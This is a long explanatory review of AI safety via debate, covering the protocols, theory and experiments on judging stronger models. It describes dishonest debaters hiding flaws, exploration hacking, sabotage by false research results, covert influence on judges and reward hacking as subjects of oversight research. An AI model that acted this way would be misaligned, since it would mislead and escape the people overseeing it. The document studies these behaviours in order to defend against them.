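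Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explain why AI systems become harder to oversee as their tasks get harder. People can show a machine how to label a photograph, and although they can't show a robot how to do a backflip, they can recognise a good one. With harder tasks, they may miss a subtle flaw in the answer. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but it might be mistaken or lying, so people may need help to judge the criticism, and then help to judge the reply. Irving and colleagues propose that two AI systems continue this exchange until they reach a claim a person can judge without help.

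### The rules of the game

The basic version has four steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner.

The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one debater loses whatever the other gains, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. After training, developers can skip the debate and just ask for an answer, because a model that kept losing with false answers should have learned not to give them.

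Suppose a judge asks two AI debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have changed her mind after each statement, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change it again. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because abandoning an answer counts as losing. The debaters never discuss the beaches or the price of flights. The idea is that a strong debater would have raised these if they mattered more than the passport.

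The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one contradiction. Irving and colleagues say experiments must show whether this is true in practice. They also admit it sounds dangerous to train powerful AI systems to be convincing, but they think it would be worse to reward both debaters for seeming honest, because the two could then agree on a lie.

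### One wrong payment among 1,024

The hope is easiest to justify when the question is a sum. Suppose a company has made 1,024 payments totalling £500,000. Alice says the total is £500,070, and Bob disputes this. The judge has no time to add up the payments, but she can look at one receipt.

In each round, Alice divides the disputed payments into two halves and states the sum of each. The judge checks that the two sums add up to Alice's previous figure, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice might begin with £240,000 for the first 512 payments, which is correct, and £260,070 for the second 512, which is £70 too much. Bob picks the second half. The number of payments in dispute falls to 256, then 128, and after ten rounds only one is left. Alice says it was £500, but the receipt shows £430, so she loses.

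Alice can't avoid this by moving the error around. Two correct halves would add up to the correct total, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob can pick it. If she puts £30 of the error in one half and £40 in the other, he can pick either. But if her original total is right, she can give correct sums in every round, and whichever receipt Bob leads the judge to will match what she said. The judge does ten additions and reads one receipt. A million payments would take only about ten more rounds.

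In this game, the debaters argue to locate their disagreement, which is then settled by examination. That is close to Popa's view that people argue to find out where they differ and use evidence to find out who is right, although Irving and colleagues wrote before him and were addressing a different problem. One difference is that only the judge has to change her mind. The debaters needn't convince each other, and Alice may have known the true total from the start.

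The judge also needs an argument of her own, because the receipt covers only one of the 1,024 payments. If it matches Alice's figure, the judge has to reason that Bob would have led her to a wrong payment if there had been one. She relies on an argument about the test, as she would with a proof that Lean has checked. But her argument assumes that Bob wanted to win and could tell which half was wrong.

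### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues generalise the example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a *polynomial-time* program, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If a single AI system gives the judge a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku, the judge can handle the larger class NP.

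In a debate, Alice has a winning strategy if she can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another statement, and so on until the judge decides in her favour. In symbols:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the statements in order, and H is the judge, who outputs 1 if Alice wins. ∃ means "there is" and marks Alice's choices, and ∀ means "for every" and marks Bob's. Complexity theorists already knew that this form can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE from a debate with polynomially many statements.

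One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A beginner could never work this out, but she could watch two perfect players finish the game, then count the score.

The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits (0s or 1s) of the transcript a judge must inspect. They find that 23 bits are enough for a calculation that a circuit of about a million components could do.

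These theorems show what is possible with perfect debaters, and the PSPACE result also assumes they have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### What the judge still has to supply

Wallace and Hampden had to negotiate their own test, and Hampden then refused to look through the telescope. AI debaters can't refuse, because the developers set the rules. In the game about payments, the rules supply nearly the whole evidentiary procedure. They set who makes the claims, who chooses what to dispute and when to stop, and they include a two-way decision criterion, under which Alice wins if the receipt matches her figure and Bob wins if it doesn't. The judge only needs to be able to read a receipt and add.

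In the debate about holidays, the rules set little beyond who speaks when. The judge has to decide what makes a holiday good and whether two weeks is soon enough to get a passport. Irving and colleagues suggest telling her to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, but she still has to work out what is useful and what is true. She may reject a sound argument because she dislikes its conclusion. If a step uses technical words she has never seen, she can check only whether it follows from steps that both debaters accept.

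The rules can at least stop debaters from changing their story. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported in 2020 on trials in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters could make an ambiguous claim, then choose its meaning once they knew which one would help them. The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the system when it makes a claim and let the opponent question that copy. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to what came later.

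No rule can help if the judge can't check the last step. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin the judge never sees. One debater says heads, the other says tails, and further debate is useless. Likewise, if the last receipt is missing, ten rounds of argument have only narrowed a dispute about £500,000 to one about £500, and the judge is still left with claims she can't check.

There may be no fact that would decide the question. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether the company spent its money *well*. They might narrow this down to one payment, for a staff party, and the judge could see the receipt and still not know whether the party was worth it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question can't be settled and argues successfully that it can't. The debater has to make that case because one who could always win by pleading ignorance would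 never answer anything.

### Debates in which nobody gives reasons

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simpler game without reasoning, called a *feature debate*. The world is a long list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. In each round, each debater reveals one fact. The judge can verify only one fact per debate, but that is enough to deter lies because the opponent can tell her which one to verify. She updates her opinion by Bayes' rule after each fact, without accounting for why the debater chose it. The debater whose answer is closer to her final opinion wins.

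The judge reaches the right answer if it depends on no more facts than there are rounds, since either debater can then reveal all of those facts alone. With one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a building is safe only if all five of its fire doors work, and there are four rounds. The honest debater shows the judge four working doors, while the opponent shows her irrelevant things, such as the carpets. If she thinks the fifth door has an even chance of working, she puts the chance that the building is safe at 50%, although it is safe.

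Kovařík and Carey call this kind of question unfair, because one side needs more facts than the other. Other questions are unstable because each new fact can reverse the answer, such as whether an odd number of lights are on. A dishonest debater can also use up time with distractions. If Bob reveals that a contract has no signature, Alice has to use a turn to reveal that a later copy was signed.

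Debates go more smoothly when each fact is independent evidence for or against a claim, because each side simply shows its strongest facts. They can still mislead. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Two facts favour the claim, with likelihood ratios of 9 and 3, and four facts count against it, each dividing the odds by 3. In a two-round debate, she sees both favourable facts and only two of the others:

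- after the debate: (9 × 3) ÷ (3 × 3) = 3, or a probability of 75%
- with all the facts: (9 × 3) ÷ (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) = 1/3, or a probability of 25%

The side with many weak facts loses to the side with a few strong ones. Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple way to spot some bad debates: swap the order in which the debaters speak. If this greatly changes who wins, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

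The payments example shows how much the feature debate model leaves out. The total depends on all 1,024 payments, so a feature debate would need 1,024 rounds to guarantee the right answer. Alice and Bob needed only ten, because Alice made claims about hundreds of payments at once and had to stand by them. Kovařík and Carey expect such commitments to be critical to the success of real debates.

### Flaws that nobody can find

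The judge of the payments relied on Bob to know which half was wrong. Suppose instead that Bob knows the true total from a bank statement but has no time to add up any of the halves. He knows that Alice is wrong but has to guess where. If she has misstated only one payment, his chance of guessing correctly in all ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so he will almost certainly lead the judge to a receipt that matches Alice's figure.

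Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A debater supports a false conclusion with a long argument that contains a few flawed steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the flaws. The problem arose in their trials, in which people debated physics questions.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

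Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. Their physics examples were harder to tell from honest arguments. They also describe a general method in which the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the main claim is true and has about an even chance of being true if the main claim is false, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

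The judge sees much the same thing whether the argument is honest or not. It is long, one debater says that it is probably sound, and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. In one honest argument, the debaters' largest disagreement about any single step was between about 100% and 96%. Small differences like this matter in a long chain. If an argument needs 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is:

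- 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 if each step is 99% reliable
- 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29 if each step is 96% reliable

Few judges can reliably tell a step that is 99% likely to be correct from one that is 96% likely. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if checking steps at random would probably reveal a flaw. That condition holds if the argument is fairly short, or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false.

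### Making the prover find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the sub-claim she picked, until they reach one that the judge can check. Alice earns more the further Bob's probabilities were from the truth, but only if she was right about the direction.

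Suppose Alice says that a number is prime because it has no factors in any of ten ranges. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but not which one, so he gives each a probability of 0.9. Alice can't tell either. If she picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and the tenth time she loses 0.9. On average, her obfuscated argument earns her no reward.

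If Bob is too sceptical and gives a probability of 0.5 to a sub-claim that an honest Alice knows is true, she can challenge it and gain 0.5. But he can still cast serious doubt on a long, sound argument without being very wrong about any part of it. If her argument has a hundred steps, all true and all necessary, Bob can give each one a probability of 0.99. This implies that the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right, if the steps are independent, yet Alice can gain only 0.01 by challenging any one of them.

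Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning small errors in the sub-claims can't greatly affect the conclusion. They measure this with a number ρ. If each sub-claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. For the hundred-step argument, ρ is 100. But suppose Alice argues that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only about 4.

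The honest prover must also know the answer to every sub-claim that might come up. If she does and her argument is stable, she can win against any estimator. For dishonest provers, the theorem guarantees an estimator who can beat them on average, even if their arguments are unstable and nobody can find the flaw. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the amount needed rises steeply with the number of sub-claims per round. The relevant factor in the theorem is 64 for two sub-claims and over a billion for ten.

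The proof also doesn't show that training will find a good enough estimator, because it proves that one exists using a method that requires knowing the right answers. The result holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The original definition of stability contained a mistake that undermined the main theorem, and a corrected version from July 2026 fixes it.

### Objecting that an argument is too delicate

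Three of the people who found and fixed the mistake have since worked with one of the original researchers to design a simpler game. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the game, in which everyone first agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the majority decides". Alice then says which sub-claims are true. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the rule, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

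If Alice claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug when most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one, even if he knows nothing about medicine. If she claims that only 50 studies support the drug, a single false claim might overturn the majority, and his chance could be as low as 1 in 50. Bob can have an argument like this second one thrown out.

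With three levels of sub-claims and a one in four chance at each, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it. To check every branch, he would have to judge 99³ claims, or nearly a million. The guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides, whatever the other does.

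The protocol doesn't help if Bob can't add up the payments. Either half could make Alice's total wrong, so he has only a one in two chance of picking the right half each time, and after ten rounds his chance is back to 1 in 1,024. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do substantially better in general if it treats human judgment as a *black box*, meaning that it can obtain people's verdicts but can't examine how they reach them.

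### When nobody has found a mistake

These protocols differ in what the judge should conclude from an unrefuted argument. In the original game, a debater who can't find a flaw loses, so an unrefuted argument counts as proof. This works if the opponent would have found any flaw. If not, the judge will accept obfuscated arguments for false claims. In the newer protocols, the prover has to give an argument robust enough that a hidden flaw would be unlikely to matter or likely to be found. The judge then rarely accepts false claims, but rejects true claims whose only known arguments are less robust.

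Suppose a judge sees 100 long arguments that nobody can refute, of which 90 are sound and 10 hide a flaw. If she accepts them all, she will be wrong 10 times. Suppose that 40 of the sound arguments can also be given in a stable form. If she requires that form and the protocol works perfectly, she will accept those 40 and never be wrong, but she will miss 50 true conclusions.

She should not treat those 50 as false, because requiring positive proof can only establish that claims are true. Experts would lose a good deal under this requirement. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can reasonably be 90% sure of many things they could never prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence comes from long experience.

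Some delicate arguments allow another kind of positive proof. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, which makes them unstable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove their mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate only the vaguer ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol for a person and a single AI model that also requires positive proof. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim will pass all ten of ten checks less than once in a thousand times.

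Whether to accept unrefuted arguments or demand positive proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Someone looking for ideas to test can accept unrefuted arguments, since the tests will catch many of the bad ones, but someone deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe to use has more reason to demand positive proof.

### Debate in a safety case

Engineers in dangerous industries often have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They worry that the system might sabotage this research, for example by reporting false results. In their scenario, the system works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back something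 like a research paper, and is then reset.

The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game gives correct answers most of the time.
3. It will stay that way in use, because the company keeps training it through debate.
4. The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

Each claim has gaps. A system might deliberately avoid good strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The claim about correct answers requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and judges without systematic biases. Random errors by judges should average out during training, but the system would learn to exploit a bias. A debater could also give a word one meaning in one sub-claim and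 another elsewhere, and a judge who saw only the last step would miss the switch. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety case this way, though they hope further research will close the gaps.

Even correct answers may not be enough, because a debater can usually win with many different true arguments and can choose among them for reasons of its own, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Its choice and ordering of facts might influence what the judge believes about some other matter. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts its estimates by amounts too small to lose the debate, and what it conveys this way can add up over many rounds. They propose checking for small errors that persist from round to round, which limits this method but doesn't prevent all others.

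*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how AI researchers use safety cases. In other industries, engineers use the safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, from design onwards. AI researchers mostly use it to justify a system that has already been built. Buhl and colleagues include training while the system is in use, but their sketch otherwise fits this description, since they start from a finished plan and ask what would show that it is safe.

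Their sketch also needs evidence about real judges and real models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, test whether debate helps a weaker AI model correctly score answers from a stronger one, and find that the judge has to check the critic's objections rather than trust them. There is less evidence about training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) credits Kenton and colleagues with the first evidence, also from 2026, that training with debate reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people wanted.

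## What experiments with debate have found

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues first tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters could see an image, but the judge, a small neural network, could not. Each debater named a digit, and then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. Once the judge could see four or six pixels, it chose between the two answers.

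The judge had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels in their strokes. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. When the debaters chose the pixels, it picked the honest debater's answer 88.9% of the time with six and 85.2% with four. The test was demanding because the dishonest debater could try all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any of them fooled the judge.

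These debaters gave no reasons. Each named an answer and showed evidence that it could select but not fake, and its opponent could reveal evidence against that answer. The judge's accuracy also depended on the dishonest debater having to name a digit in advance. Without that rule, the dishonest debater won whenever the judge made any mistake, and accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

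Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8. The debaters could reveal only pixels from the strokes, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge a dark gap where an 8 would have had a line. Irving and colleagues think this rule probably explains the pattern. If so, these lies succeeded without anyone breaking the rules, because the rules excluded the evidence that would have exposed them.

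They also built a website where people could play a version with words. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, and each may show the judge only one pixel during the debate. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing explanations until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice can then reveal. She seldom needs to, because Bob could reveal the pixel himself if she were lying about it, so the judge can believe her if he doesn't. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie, but they did not run a formal experiment.

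### Stories the judge can't read

In later experiments, the debaters argued about a story instead of a picture. Most used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, and gave the judge one right answer and one wrong one. Only the debaters could read the text.

The first results were discouraging. In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for both answers. One study had a single round of arguments, and the other added a round of counter-arguments. The arguments did not make human judges significantly more accurate in either study. However, judges in the single-round study did improve when they saw snippets of the text that people had picked out.

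Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, to debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Quotations that matched the story word for word appeared in yellow, so the judge knew they were genuine.

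The experiment compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who must argue for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. The consultant had twice as much space as a debater, so the judge could receive the same amount of text per round in either format. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or contained mistakes.

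They also scored the judges' confidence, using the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1. Giving the right answer 95% scores about −0.07, but giving the wrong one 95% scores about −4.3, so a few confident mistakes can lower the average a lot. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Although judges of consultancies were right about three times out of four, they would have scored better by staying at 50% and stopping at once.

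Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 consultants with the wrong answer fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. GPT-4 also wasted space in debates, where the judge had already seen 35% of the text it quoted.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. After three rounds, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for consultancy and 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters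 became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did. Selecting for persuasion helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one, but in consultancy it helped those with the wrong answer more.

### What a verified quote leaves open

In all these experiments with hidden stories, the judge could read only the passages quoted from the text. A *verified quote* is one that software has matched to the story. The match confirms that the words are there, but it doesn't establish what they show or reveal what the debater left out.

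In one debate about a science fiction story, two debaters disagreed about why a family was travelling together. The first argued that they were missionaries who wanted to colonise planets, and quoted a character called Reba, who says they can have all the babies they want. The second argued that they hoped to make money, and quoted Grampa boasting that he had made a hundred million dollars. Even if both quotes are accurate, neither comes close to proving the debater's answer, because people who aren't missionaries also want children, and Grampa could boast about an old fortune whatever the reason for the trip.

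The judge and the debaters therefore have a procedure for settling by evidence whether a quote is accurate. Which answer is right is still left to argument, because they have no decision criterion for which words would make which answer right.

The consultancies show how badly selective quotation can mislead judges, even when every quote is genuine. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of theirs. Asking for contrary evidence often didn't help, because if the consultant produced none, the judge couldn't tell whether there was none or the consultant was hiding it.

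An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage, but has to find it and see why it matters. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debater with the right answer chose quotes poorly. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the mistaken verdicts in their debates to a similar failure. The debaters had little room for poorly chosen quotes, since an average debate between people revealed only 3.5% of the story.

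Human consultants quoted slightly more per round than human debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could rely less on quotes because a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. The judge then relies on the opponent to find any mistake, as with the disputed payments.

### How much the replies matter

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo adjusted to give more realistic probabilities. They rewarded the debaters for convincing the judge, whether or not their answer was right, and the judge's accuracy still rose by four percentage points. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had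 before training. Models trained as consultants also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve with them.

To find out why debate does better than consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues added two formats in between:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who may have either answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
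| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can answer the other's opening speech | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate appear before anyone replies to the other side. The judge was also about as accurate after single-round debates, which have no replies, as after two-round debates. So in this experiment the judge benefited mainly from being able to compare a case for each answer. This fits poorly with the original theory, which relies on debaters exposing each other's lies, although these small models may have been bad at refuting each other.

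The result also bears on why debate didn't help Parrish's judges but did help later ones. Michael and colleagues thought their debates had worked because they were longer, more flexible and more interactive. Length and interaction now look like weaker explanations, because Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could ask questions during a debate were no more accurate than those who only read it, and that extra rounds did not help their AI judges.

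The quality of the quotes seems to explain more. Snippets helped Parrish's judges, but arguments did not. GPT-4 kept repeating its quotes in the experiment where debate had no advantage, while Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters used longer quotes and more quotes that were verified. But stronger debaters probably also argue better, so these comparisons can't show that the quotes caused the difference.

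Debate's advantage is also larger when the judge in a consultancy is gullible, because such a judge's accuracy is easy to beat. Arnesen and colleagues point out that Khan's AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer, so a judge who agrees with 90 out of 100 can be right at most 60 times, by accepting all 50 right answers and rejecting 10 of the wrong ones.

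### When the judge can see the whole problem

Someone who oversees a more capable AI system may have all the relevant information and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two kinds of task. Three of its nine sets of questions came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and it and three weaker models served as judges.

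Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat. Most judges did better with debate than alone when an article was hidden from them, though they did better still when they could read the article.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped little or not at all. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate than on its own, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models' training had prepared them better for answering questions than for judging debates.

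They also looked at what happens when the expert can choose its side. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be equally accurate but never catch a mistake. Judges who heard only one consultant behaved rather like this, and were about as easy to convince when it was wrong as when it was right. When there was also an opponent, judges rejected a few more right answers but caught many more wrong ones. This could be better for training even if overall accuracy stays the same, because rewarding wrong answers teaches a model to give them.

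By 2026 researchers had much stronger models to test. Elasky and colleagues did not assign sides. One model solved a problem, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles whose solutions a computer could check. For comparison, the same solver defended its solution without a critic. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which combines how well a judge identifies correct solutions with how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

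Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge usually worked through the problem itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

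Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, and the critic says it fails if all the numbers are negative. The judge can try the program by hand on −3 and −5. If it starts from 0 and replaces that only with a larger number, it will wrongly return 0. The critic showed the judge where to look, but the judge has now seen the mistake and doesn't need to trust the critic. A judge who only notes that the critic disagrees still has to decide which model to trust.

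Elasky and colleagues also found that replies made no measurable difference. The judge did just as well after reading only the critic's opening statement, which makes a single independent criticism a shorter alternative to a full debate when the aim is to label an answer.

It is less clear how models change when they train on such labels. The evidence that debate reduces reward hacking comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Kenton and other researchers compared training that used a critic with no assigned side to ordinary training on scores from an AI judge. But in another 2026 study, Wells and colleagues found that debaters trained with a weaker AI judge improved at mathematical reasoning and also learned to exploit the judge. The two studies set up debate and training differently, so they don't necessarily conflict.

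### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science fiction stories had no reason to prefer either answer, but people usually bring opinions to a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

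*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a larger 2026 project with 507 human participants. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known subjects in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Someone who believes this will probably also accept a false claim about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s.

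Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who saw a consultancy. The debate group had more room to improve, since it started ten points lower, and it finished only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised the final figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other afterwards brought no further improvement.

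Results for the AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 47.5%. Most of these models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had little to learn from a debate and it could still confuse them. In other trials, the researchers instructed the models to hold a false belief but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief after the debate may be following the instruction to hold it rather than judging badly.

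Some of the AI judges also discussed their verdicts in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This suggests mixing models protects a panel from shared mistakes, but the judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, which may have contributed.

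### Questions without a right answer

In all these experiments, researchers could measure how often the judge was right, but on moral questions and matters of opinion they can measure only who persuades the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked models for their views before a debate and then told them about a judge with the opposite outlook. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had favoured themselves.

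Two of the researchers, Spinelli and Carro, report in their summary, *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?*, that the experiment covered 145 scenarios and four leading models. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed beforehand. That would help make models sincere, but a sincere debater can be mistaken, and in a debate about whether a lie was justified, the opponent has no hidden page to quote that would show the mistake. Yet when the researchers compared the arguments directly, those that went against the debater's own view got higher ratings for quality.

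### Separating the evidence from the arguments

Human judges reached 84% or 88% accuracy in the story experiments, where they had verified quotes, and judges in the experiment on scientific claims reached 57.6% without them. The questions, the debaters and the judges' initial opinions also differed, so the quotes may not fully explain the gap. No published experiment appears to keep the arguments the same and vary only whether the judge can check the evidence.

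Khan and colleagues came closest to testing arguments and evidence separately. In an appendix, they report debates and consultancies in which the experts could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to quotes made the judge less accurate because the arguments helped the expert with the wrong answer more than the expert with the right one. But the experts produced new material for each condition, and an expert who can't explain a quote may well choose a different one. The only judge in this experiment was GPT-4 Turbo, which might be easier to persuade than a person. The researchers also surveyed 16 of their human judges, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

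A cleaner experiment would start with finished debates, including some with false quotes, and give randomly chosen judges different versions of them. Half the judges would see only the quotes, and half would also see the arguments, word for word the same. Within each half, some judges would be able to check, because software would mark each quote as true or false and let them open the surrounding page. Suppose the results were:

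| | Can't check | Can check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes only | 60% | 75% |
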